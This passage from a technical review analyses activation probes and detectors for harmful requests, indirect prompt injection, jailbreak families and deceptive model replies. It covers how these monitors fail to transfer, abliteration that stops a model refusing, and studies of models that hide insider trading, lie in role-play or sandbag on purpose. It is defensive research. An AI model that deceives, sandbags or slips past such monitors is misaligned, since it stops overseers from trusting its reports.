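The benchmark affects the score far more than the detector does. Geometry-Lite's AUROC on an unfamiliar benchmark ranges from 0.763 for BeaverTails to 0.996 for XSTest. The network in *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses the full activation without compression, and its F1 is still much higher on WildJailbreak (99.1%) than on BeaverTails (82.7%). Its WildJailbreak test includes only the plainly worded prompts, not the adversarial ones.

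### Fisher's discriminant on attention scores

An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in data, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads during a task. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) presents AttnDA, which uses Fisher's discriminant to detect these injections. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the work.

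AttnDA's inputs are attention scores. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which distribute weights over earlier tokens and so determine how much each one influences the current token. For each head, AttnDA computes how much of the last token's attention goes to the user's instruction:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

In Qwen2-1.5B, this gives 336 focus scores per input. An earlier detector, Attention Tracker, is based on the assumption that an injection draws attention away from the instruction. It selects the heads whose focus drops sharply during attacks in the training data and averages their scores with equal weight.

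AttnDA gives every head its own weight:

weight = (m₁ − m₂) / ((1 − ε)(v₁ + v₂) + ε)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the head's focus under attack, and m₂ and v₂ are the same quantities for harmless inputs. Using only variances makes the covariance matrices diagonal. The small constant ε is the ridge term, which keeps a head with a very small estimated variance from dominating the score.

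Kawasaki and Lee tested five models on four datasets. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC after training on the same dataset, followed by the average AUROC after training on each of the other three.

| Test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Logistic regression on last-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, short prompts | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| AgentDojo, multi-step tasks | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.56 |
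| InjecAgent, tool use | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.62 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.56 |

AttnDA clearly succeeds only on AgentDojo, and only when trained on data from AgentDojo. In Qwen2, about 42% of heads focus more on the instruction during an AgentDojo attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads by design, while AttnDA gives them positive weights. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly all the useful heads focus less on the instruction during an attack, so a detector trained on those datasets learns little that helps it on AgentDojo.

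Kawasaki and Lee also tried other covariance estimates, for Qwen2 trained on AgentDojo.

| Covariance | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.513 | 0.411 |
| Correlations within each layer only | 0.983 | 0.574 | 0.310 | 0.262 |
| Diagonal | 0.883 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.836 |
| None (mean difference) | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.310 | 0.738 |

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that attacks usually score lower than harmless inputs. The diagonal estimate is the only one that works on all four datasets. The paper describes it as the best on every unfamiliar dataset, but the full covariance estimate is better on deepset. The full estimate's poor transfer is unsurprising, because a covariance matrix for 336 heads has about 57,000 distinct entries and AgentDojo supplied only 51 examples for training and testing together. The diagonal estimate's advantage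 may not hold with more data.

Small samples also limit the main comparison. InjecAgent has only 16 harmless examples, so one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of at least 6%. Kawasaki and Lee report only AUROC, and these data couldn't support an estimate of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Telltale words

Words that appear mostly in harmful or mostly in harmless prompts can produce a high AUROC even in a model that has barely been trained. Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions during the training of OLMo 3 7B, whose intermediate versions are public. At each of 39 stages, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from Alpaca, separately for seven kinds of harm. On held-out prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training.

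An untrained network assigns each token a fixed random vector. Although the network can't represent harm, a linear probe can learn from these vectors that certain tokens occur mostly in harmful prompts. Maruyama and Pace suspect that this explains the result, and they tested the idea in two ways.

First, a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words. AUROC early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy violations. A second test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same sentences. When both versions had the same sentence structure, the untrained model scored close to chance and AUROC mostly rose during training. When the harmless versions had different phrasing and sentence structure, early scores were high again. High scores can therefore come from differences in sentence form as well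 as vocabulary.

The fully trained OLMo model still scored highly on the reworded prompts, so detectors on finished models may recognise more than words. Even so, a high AUROC for separating AdvBench or BeaverTails from Alpaca is poor evidence that a direction represents harm.

A telltale feature can also make a detector worse in use. Suppose we add a third number to the two-population example, and it responds to a full stop at the end of the prompt. It has a variance of 1 and averages 0 for safe requests and 4 for class A, only because the class A requests come from a dataset that uses full stops. LDA then gives the weights (1/3, 2, 4), and AUROC rises from 0.94 to above 0.999. If attackers leave out the full stop, the third number averages 0 in both classes and AUROC drops to 0.78. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector then catches 11% of class A, compared with 46% for a detector trained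 without the third number.

The same weakness causes false alarms in expert conversations. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for chemical and biological weapons requests flagged harmless scientific discussions because of a few technical terms. The false alarms persisted even though earlier developers had included many harmless technical texts in the training data. He and colleagues attribute this to the rule for combining token scores, which gives most weight to the highest-scoring passages.

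Their probe instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and its training penalises isolated peaks in harmless conversations. Suppose four windows of a harmless chat score 6, 0, 0 and 0, and those of a harmful one score 4, 4, 3 and 3. The harmless chat has the higher maximum, 6 against 4, but the harmful one has the higher average, 3.5 against 1.5. He and colleagues report that their changes closed 31% of the gap between the probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, raising the AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.982, and improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36%.

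### What text alone achieves

On a carelessly built benchmark, a classifier can get near-perfect scores from the text alone. In Llorente-Saguer's unprocessed data, every AdvBench prompt ends in punctuation and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that checks only for final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99, higher than any of the fitted directions. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting, which fixes this particular flaw.

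The study's remaining text baseline is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the prompt's words are under the model. It scores only 0.52 to 0.67, but it isn't designed to detect harmful vocabulary. A classifier that counts words would be a stronger baseline, and neither this study nor Geometry-Lite includes one. Random directions score 0.54 to 0.74, which suggests that the prompt collections still differ in some easily detected way. Length is one possible difference, because the highest value over many tokens tends to be larger than the highest value over a few.

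WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 also use only text, and both outperformed the directions. A probe can still be useful when a text classifier matches it, because the probe needs much less compute than a second language model. But if a simple word count matched the probe, the probe would save no compute, and its accuracy would not be evidence that it measures anything beyond vocabulary.

### Harmful requests, injections and the model's own conduct

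*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, HERALD and Geometry-Lite are all about detecting harmful requests. AttnDA's labels indicate whether an input contains an injection, regardless of whether the model follows it. All of these detectors could therefore score perfectly without detecting any misconduct by the model.

The Soft-AUC direction measures whether a request is harmful, not whether the model complies. It detects harmful requests almost equally well before and after a model is abliterated (edited to stop refusing), even though the edit greatly changes the model's behaviour. The study's stated maximum change in AUROC is 0.003, but its tables show changes of up to 0.007.

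There is less evidence about models' own conduct than about harmful requests (a later section covers probes for deception). Wilhelm and colleagues trained their reward-hacking monitor on labels that recorded which adapter was in use. Baez and colleagues compared their sycophancy probes with word frequencies, which the studies of harmful requests did not do. The probes' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher in three of four cases, and 0.08 higher in the fourth, opinion sycophancy in Llama.

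## Can a few dimensions tell several kinds of unsafe behaviour apart?

Two dimensions can be enough to tell two kinds of unsafe request from safe requests and from each other, but only if the training labels distinguish the two kinds. If one label covers both, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) keeps a single direction, which detects each kind less reliably. How much reliability a real detector loses depends on how far apart the directions for different harms are in the model's activations, and measurements of that distance so far disagree.

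### A second unsafe class in the worked example

In the two-population example, safe requests average (0, 0) and class A averages (3, 2). The requests about poisons, which average (6, −1) and have the same spread, now have their own labelled examples and form class B. Whitening moves A to (1, 2) and B to (2, −1), both √5 ≈ 2.24 from the safe average. The directions from the safe average to A and B are at right angles, because their dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

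LDA can find at most two directions with three labels, so it keeps both dimensions here. With 4,096 numbers, it would keep the plane through the three class means and do the same calculation there. In terms of the original numbers, the score for A is x₁ + 6x₂ and the score for B is 2x₁ − 3x₂. Each score averages 15 for its own class and 0 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 6.71. A detector can flag a request if either score is high enough. To tell A from B, it picks the class with the higher score, which is right 94% of the time because the averages for A and B are √10 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations apart.

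Now suppose that A and B share the label "unsafe" and are equally common. Their combined average is (1.5, 0.5) in whitened coordinates, so LDA chooses the direction (3, 1), which is x₁ + x₂ in the original numbers. Merging also adds the gap between A and B to the spread within the unsafe class, but that gap is at right angles to (3, 1), so it doesn't change the direction. A and B both average 5 on this score, with a standard deviation of 3.16. Their separation from safe requests falls from 2.24 to 1.58.

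| Training labels | Score | A caught | B caught | Safe requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, A | x₁ + 6x₂ | 87% | 13% | 13% |
| Safe, A, B | x₁ + 6x₂ or 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 87% | 87% | 21% |
| Safe, unsafe | x₁ + x₂ | 79% | 79% | 21% |

With two scores, a safe request can cause a false alarm on either one. At the old threshold of 7.5, the two-score detector would flag 25% of safe requests, so the table uses 8.1, which gives the same false-positive rate as the merged detector. A and B have the same distribution on the merged score, so no classifier applied to that score can tell them apart.

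The loss is worse when one kind is rare. If 90% of the unsafe examples are A, the merged direction turns towards A. With as many safe examples as unsafe ones and a threshold midway between the two averages, the detector catches 87% of A and only 35% of B. Giving A and B equal weight during fitting returns B's detection rate to 79% but lowers A's.

### Fifty-five subcategories, almost one direction

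Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for separate directions for 55 subcategories of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. The harmful prompts came from CatQA, which has 11 categories of five subcategories each. For each subcategory, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell ten harmful prompts from the same ten harmless Alpaca prompts. The probes worked on the output of the attention step in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at every token.

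The team then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds a sequence of directions that best reproduce the rows of a matrix. The square of each singular value σ measures how much of the rows' total squared length lies along the corresponding direction. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + ... + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + ... + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

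In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction held at least 95% of the squared length of all 55 probes. The probes in Qwen2-7B also lay mostly along one direction, but less strongly.

Information about harm doesn't seem to be confined to one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. Both figures may be too high, because each probe used 20 prompts and tokens from the same prompt probably appeared in both the training and the test data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a larger drop with a different procedure. After the mean-difference direction was removed, a refitted direction using the last token of the chat-formatted prompt had an average AUROC of 0.78.

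Shah and colleagues also removed the directions while Llama was answering 100 harmful prompts. Llama responded safely to 89% of the prompts with nothing removed, and to 91% both when they removed all 55 directions and when they removed only the main one. They take the similarity between the two removals as support for a low rank. But a change of two prompts out of 100 could easily be chance, and two effects close to zero would look alike whatever the rank.

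Pushing Llama's activations away from the main direction had a much larger effect. The share of safe responses rose to as much as 100%, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 94% to 50%, and performance on a general knowledge test dropped slightly. In Qwen2-7B, the same attack succeeded every time with or without the push.

### A shared notion of harm, or the same ten safe prompts?

All 55 probes could point the same way because the model has a general notion of harm, or merely because all of them contrast harmful prompts with the same safe ones. A probe's direction is roughly the difference between the mean for its subcategory and the mean for safe prompts. This difference has two parts:

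(subcategory mean − mean of all harmful prompts) + (mean of all harmful prompts − safe mean)

The second part is identical for all 55 probes. It includes whatever distinguishes harmful from harmless content, but also every other difference between CatQA questions and those ten Alpaca prompts, including topic, length and sentence form. If this part is large, the effective rank will be 1, whether harmfulness or one of the other differences made it large.

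In the worked example's whitened coordinates, A is (1, 2) and B is (2, −1). These directions have equal length and are at right angles, so their effective rank is 2. Suppose we add the third number that responds to full stops, and it averages 0 for safe requests and 8 for both unsafe classes. The directions become (1, 2, 8) and (2, −1, 8). Their squared singular values are 133 and 5, so one direction holds 96% of the total and the effective rank is 1. The remaining 4% contains everything that distinguishes A from B, and a classifier that uses it is right 94% of the time, as before.

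Subcategories can therefore be easy to tell apart even when the effective rank is 1. To find out how many dimensions separate them, a researcher would subtract the average of the 55 directions before applying SVD.

Shah and colleagues also ran a test that ignores the part the weight vectors share. They grouped the vectors with k-means clustering, which depends only on differences between vectors, and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072. Either these directions don't reflect the categories, or ten prompts are too few to estimate how the directions differ.

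Better-matched safe prompts make the shared part easier to interpret. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. For example, they paired a plan for growing illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor space with one for growing heirloom tomatoes there. They computed a general harm direction from pairs across all 11 CatQA categories, and a separate direction for each category from 100 pairs in that category. They then subtracted the general component from each category's direction and called the remainder the category residual.

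Park and colleagues added each residual to a model's activations for a harmless instruction and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In all three models they tested, the residuals for hate and for adult content made the model answer yes most often. The residuals for four other categories, including physical harm and privacy violation, had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little or none. The ranking of categories was similar across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. For hate and adult content, some of the harm signal therefore lies outside the shared direction. They didn't test the residuals as detectors, so their results don't show how many more harmful requests an extra dimension would catch.

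### Harm directions and refusal directions

A model represents refusal in much the same way whatever the request is about, but its representation of harm varies more. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used mean differences to compute a harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole formatted prompt. The prompt ends with fixed tokens that introduce the model's reply. In a summary of the work, they explain that they looked at these two positions because deleting the fixed tokens made models refuse far less often.

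To check that the harm and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harm direction to the activations changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though it makes models refuse ordinary requests.

Zhao and colleagues then computed both directions separately for each CatQA category. In Qwen2-7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Llama-3-8B also had distinct harm directions, but those of the older Llama-2-7B were more alike.

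They also tried to make Qwen2 judge hateful requests harmless by subtracting a harm direction from the activations.

| Direction subtracted | Hateful requests judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The average direction, which a merged label would give, had about half the effect of the category's own direction. The result for adult content suggests that some categories could share a label with little loss.

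Part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.89 may come from the choice of token. The last token of the formatted prompt is the same for every request, while the last token of an instruction can be any word or punctuation mark. This adds variation unrelated to harm, which makes the estimates noisier and lowers their cosine similarities. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a related problem in its own data, where 84% of harmful instructions end in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. This difference may explain most of what its harm direction measures. Punctuation is less likely to explain the steering results, because a direction that encoded only punctuation would be unlikely to change a model's judgement of hateful requests.

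*HarmThoughts* (2026) also provides some evidence about models' own conduct. It compares directions for four pairs of harmful behaviours in models' written reasoning and reports that the behaviours have distinct directions in all four models it covers.

### Dangerous words and dangerous actions

A language model that plans a robot's actions can receive an instruction that sounds harmless but is physically dangerous. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such requests physical jailbreaks, for example "microwave an egg". It calls requests with openly dangerous wording, such as "ignite the curtain", textual jailbreaks. Neither kind has to be a jailbreak in the usual sense. The paper uses 600 household instructions from SafeAgentBench, of which 300 are safe, 113 are textual jailbreaks and 187 are physical jailbreaks.

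For each kind, the researchers computed two directions, the mean difference from safe instructions and the weights of a logistic regression probe. They measured the angle between the two kinds' directions with each method, then tested each probe on the kind it wasn't trained on.

| Model | Angle, mean differences | Angle, probe weights | Physical caught by textual probe | Textual caught by physical probe |
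|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49° | 76° | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55° | 74° | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63° | 72° | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68° | 72° | 32% | 85% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 33° | 77° | 38% | 67% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 59° | 71° | 26% | 72% |

Much of the 76° angle between the two kinds is noise. Wang and colleagues pooled the 300 unsafe instructions of both kinds, repeatedly split them at random into groups of 113 and 187, and trained probes on each group. With unlimited data, the two random groups would give the same direction and an angle of 0°. In Qwen2.5-3B the average angle was 60°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, so the real split gives an angle only 16° larger than a random one. If noise reduces the cosines of both angles by the same factor, the true angle between the two kinds is about 60°. The researchers ran this control on one model and only for probe weights.

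How the two kinds are defined also affects the angle. An instruction counted as textual if it contained one of 25 keywords, so the textual probe could partly succeed by recognising those words. A classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95% of textual and 70% of physical dangers.

A probe trained on both textual and physical dangers under the single label "unsafe" caught 94% of the textual and 81% of the physical ones in the 3B model, with a false-positive rate of 14%. As with the two sycophancy subtypes in Llama, one direction can detect both kinds if the training data includes both. The probes trained on only one kind may transfer better than their results suggest, because their listed false-positive rate is 0%. At a threshold that allowed 14%, they would have caught more of the other kind.

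Wang and colleagues also measured how well the two directions could stand in for the full activation. In the 3B model, a threshold on the textual direction alone misclassified 163 of the 600 instructions, and one on the physical direction alone misclassified 159. A classifier using both directions misclassified 148, while the probe on the full activation misclassified 83, or about 14%. Adding a second direction therefore helped a little, but most of the gap to the full probe remained.

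### Jailbreak families in several regions

Jailbreaks made by different methods can produce quite different activations. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the first three principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families of jailbreak and several sets of harmless prompts. The families differed in location and spread. Some families overlapped with harmless prompts, including the harmful-sounding ones from XSTest.

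The separation between families is stronger evidence than the overlap with harmless prompts. Projecting onto principal components never increases the distance between two activations, so families that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in all 4,096 dimensions. Families that overlap with harmless prompts in the plot may still be separate from them in the full activations, as Gemma's two sycophancy subtypes were from each other. Dang and colleagues therefore caution that the plots don't establish whether a shared safety direction exists.

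Families in different places can still lie on the same side of one boundary. In the worked example, a boundary on x₁ + x₂ catches 79% of both A and B. The differences in spread also cause a problem for LDA, which assumes that all classes share a covariance. A threshold that suits a compact family may miss much of a scattered one.

### When to label subclasses separately

Separate labels are necessary if the response depends on the kind of harm. An operator may want to answer requests about self-harm with a support message but send requests about weapons to a reviewer, which isn't possible with a single merged score.

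If the only aim is to flag unsafe requests, whether to label two classes separately or merge them depends on the number of examples and the angle between the classes' directions. Separate labels give each class its best direction when data is unlimited, but when examples are few, merging two classes of equal size can work better because it doubles the data used to estimate the direction.

The table shows this for the worked example with 4,094 useless numbers added, each with a variance of 1. It assumes that safe examples are plentiful, that the engineer knows all the variances, and that each threshold lies midway between the true average scores. Each accuracy figure is for telling one unsafe class from safe requests. In the last two columns, B has moved so that its whitened direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A's.

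| Examples per unsafe class | Right angle, separate | Right angle, merged | Cosine 0.6, separate | Cosine 0.6, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 83% | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 87% | 79% | 87% | 84% |

Merging classes at right angles is worse at every sample size. At a cosine of 0.6, merging is better below about 700 examples per class. When examples are very scarce, merging is better if the cosine c is above √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 (an angle below 66°). This is because merging divides the estimation noise by √2 but also multiplies the gap between average scores by (1 + c)/2.

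The harm directions of Zhao and colleagues have an average cosine of 0.6 for hate, which is high enough that merging a few dozen examples makes sense. The textual and physical dangers are close to the point where merging and separating work equally well. Both comparisons are rough because the researchers measured cosines without whitening the activations. Estimation noise also makes classes look further apart than they are, so an engineer should compare any measured angle with the angle between random splits, as Wang and colleagues did.

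False positives can also accumulate as the number of classes grows. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes by flagging a prompt if any one of them did. If each probe had a 1% false-positive rate and the probes made independent errors, the combination would flag 42% of safe prompts. Their combined detector averaged only 65% accuracy on new data, a mix of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless maths problems. LDA with many labels also needs a strict threshold to limit false positives, but it is simpler to fit than separate probes because all classes share one covariance estimate and each additional label requires only one more mean.

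A few dozen examples of a new class can appear to help more than they do. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a prompt's activations with the average harmful and harmless activations, and tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset. With Qwen2, adding about 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful group raised detection of that category from 22% to 94%. But detection of hate also rose from 40% to 92%, and of violence from 37% to 88%, although the added examples were about neither. The detector may have adapted to the dataset's style or begun to flag more prompts in general. The results by category don't include a false-positive rate, which would help check the second explanation.

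Annotators should record the subclass of each unsafe example even when the engineer plans to merge the subclasses into one detector. The engineer can then fit both merged and separate detectors and compare their recall for each subclass on held-out data at the same false-positive rate. If the only label is "unsafe", nobody can check whether the merged detector misses almost all of one subclass.

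## Does the projection detect kinds of unsafe behaviour absent from training?

A projection detects a new kind of unsafe behaviour only if that kind moves activations in roughly the same direction as the kinds in the training data. Performance on new kinds varies a lot. One probe trained on lies in role-play scenarios reached an AUROC of 0.87 on false denials of insider trading but only 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. So far, nobody can reliably predict how well a projection will detect a new kind without labelled examples of it.

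### What an unseen class must share with a labelled one

In the two-population example, a detector fitted only to safe requests and class A flags 13% of class B, the requests about poisons. This is the same as its false-positive rate on safe requests, even though classes A and B are both 2.24 standard deviations from the safe average after whitening.

The general condition follows from the whitened picture. Let q_A and q_B be the whitened differences between each class's mean and the safe mean, and θ the angle between them. The LDA score for A measures position along q_A. If B has the same spread as the other classes, its separation from safe requests on that score is

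separation of B = ‖q_B‖ cos θ

Here ‖q_B‖ is B's separation from safe data along its own best direction, so cos θ is the fraction of that separation the detector keeps. If θ is a right angle, the detector keeps none of it, however far B is from safe data. The table applies this to unseen classes at the same distance as B, with the threshold unchanged.

| Cosine with A | AUROC | Share of the unseen class flagged |
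|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 13% |
| −0.6 | 0.17 | 1% |

If the cosine is negative, the detector flags the unseen class less often than it flags safe requests. This also happens with real probes in some of the results below.

If several classes have labels, LDA keeps all the directions that connect their whitened means. The projection can detect an unseen class only through the part of its mean that lies in the space those directions span. If unsafe behaviours pointed in random directions, labelling more classes would help very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 14 random directions capture about 0.3% of another vector's squared length, equivalent to a cosine of 0.06. Detecting unseen kinds therefore requires real behaviours to be far more aligned with each other than random directions are.

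The covariance-weighted similarity that Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer is closely related to this cosine. Across ten datasets about truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, it accounted for 98% of the differences in AUROC. But computing it requires labelled examples from the new dataset, so engineers can use it to explain why a probe failed but not to predict failure on a kind of behaviour that nobody has collected yet. Ying and colleagues suggest that a method might one day find the new dataset's direction without labels.

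### Choosing principal components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer by discarding principal components. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained probes on 231 replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave in role-play scenarios with an opportunity to lie. They then tested the probes in three other settings:

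- **Insider Trading Report:** the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- **Insider Trading Confirm:** the model has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- **Sandbagging:** instructions tell the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

The researchers averaged layer-15 activations over each reply and ran PCA on the role-play data, keeping the top 100 components. All probes used logistic regression.

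| Probe | Report | Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

(On Confirm the original probe already did well, and the different selections scored about the same.)

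The last row shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in every setting. The role-play probe does worse because it weights the components badly. If scores are normally distributed and the target-trained probe is close to the best possible, the formula above implies whitened cosines of about 0.36, 0.70 and 0.24 for the three settings.

Yoo and Skapars produced the second row with a greedy search. It starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled target data, refitting the weights on role-play data each time. It stops when no remaining component would raise AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, the search selected 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

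These scores are an upper bound on performance for an unseen class, as the researchers acknowledge, because the search needs labelled examples of the behaviour that is supposed to be unseen. The researchers scored each selection on a held-out fifth of the target data, but that fifth comes from the same dataset. Anyone with those labels could train a probe on them directly and get 0.936 on Report.

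Selecting the components is itself a form of training. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 components out of 100. Even if the role-play weights were unrelated to insider trading, about half would have the right sign by chance, and a search guided by target labels could keep those and drop the others. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the 0.929 comes from this effect, but the paper reports no such control.

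The lists of chosen components are another reason for caution, because they give little evidence that one set of components tracks deception in every setting. When the search used all the target data, Report and Sandbagging shared three components, Confirm and Sandbagging shared two, and Report and Confirm shared none. That is five matches in total, and random lists of the same lengths would have about four.

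Simpler ways of choosing components did worse than the greedy search. Choosing those with the most variance did much worse on Report and Sandbagging. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as using the full activation. Choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target worked well on Report, but on Sandbagging the resulting role-play probe scored below chance.

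Only the third row of the table bears on unseen classes, because it uses no target data. For each component, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated no component above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that it rated 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that mainly distinguished medical leave from project updates was rated only 3, although the greedy search had chosen it for two of the three settings.

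This selection closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.881 corresponds to 26% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.662 to 4%. The researchers compared the 19 components with the 19 of highest variance and with the remaining 81, but not with random sets of 19. They also used only one model and one training set, so the improvement on Report may not carry over to others.

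### A universal probe or one for each type

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single probe can detect many types of deception. They trained probes on short factual statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The researchers varied the prompts to target 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and forgery, and also tried many general wordings. They evaluated the probes on ten datasets of replies by Gemma 2 9B.

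| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The average AUROC gain of 0.108 is another upper bound, because the researchers ran every type-specific probe on each dataset and kept the highest score, which favours scores that are high by chance. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so an AUROC near 0.75 has a sampling error of about 0.07. MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, supplies 30% of the average gain. AUROC on MASK rose from 0.374 to 0.697, while the average gain on the other nine datasets was 0.084.

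Natarajan and colleagues also tested matching when the type is known in advance, using a new dataset they generated for each of the 16 types. The matched probe beat the generic one on 12 types and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance, so matching has some value. But on the other 8 types, at least three probes aimed at something else did better than the matched one.

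The researchers recommend that organisations decide which types of deception worry them and choose probes accordingly. This helps with a type that somebody has thought of but has no examples of, since writing a pair of prompts takes minutes. It doesn't help with types nobody anticipated, though an existing probe might detect one that resembles a known type. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so a probe for one of these would probably detect much of what the others do. The probe for citing made-up sources was in a group of its own.

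Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than anything else the team varied. The choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. An engineer who wants broader coverage therefore has more reason to vary the instructions to deceive than to collect more facts. Even so, probes trained on examples from each evaluation dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, far above the best type-specific probes. As with the role-play probe, the activations contain the information, but training on other data doesn't find the right direction.

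### New domains and new styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured transfer between three deception datasets in four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters). One dataset uses a system prompt that instructs the model to answer factual questions falsely, another uses role-play that requires a character to deceive, and the third comes from MASK. Each cell in the table gives AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model, then the 27-billion-parameter model.

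| Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The probes are almost perfect on their own datasets but mostly useless on the others. Several scores are far below 0.5, which corresponds to a negative cosine. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the facts probe scores an honest MASK reply higher than a deceptive one 85% of the time, so an operator who relied on it would mostly flag honest replies. A probe that works in one model can also fail in a larger one, as when the role-play probe's score on MASK falls from 0.854 to 0.222.

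The best layer differs between datasets, so Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the target. In the 27-billion-parameter model, average transfer fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574. However, 0.602 is supposed to be the mean of the transfer scores in the table, which is actually 0.418. Until this discrepancy is explained, the check can't rule out layer choice as a cause.

The poor transfer between datasets is much better evidence against a universal deception direction than Kumar's comparison of principal components. Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception, partly because the first component alone scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on the facts dataset, while five components scored above 0.90. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the first component is the direction of greatest variance, which may have little to do with deception. A linear probe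 on five components still uses one direction, because it computes a single weighted sum. So does a linear probe on the full activation, and those probes scored at least 0.998 on this dataset.

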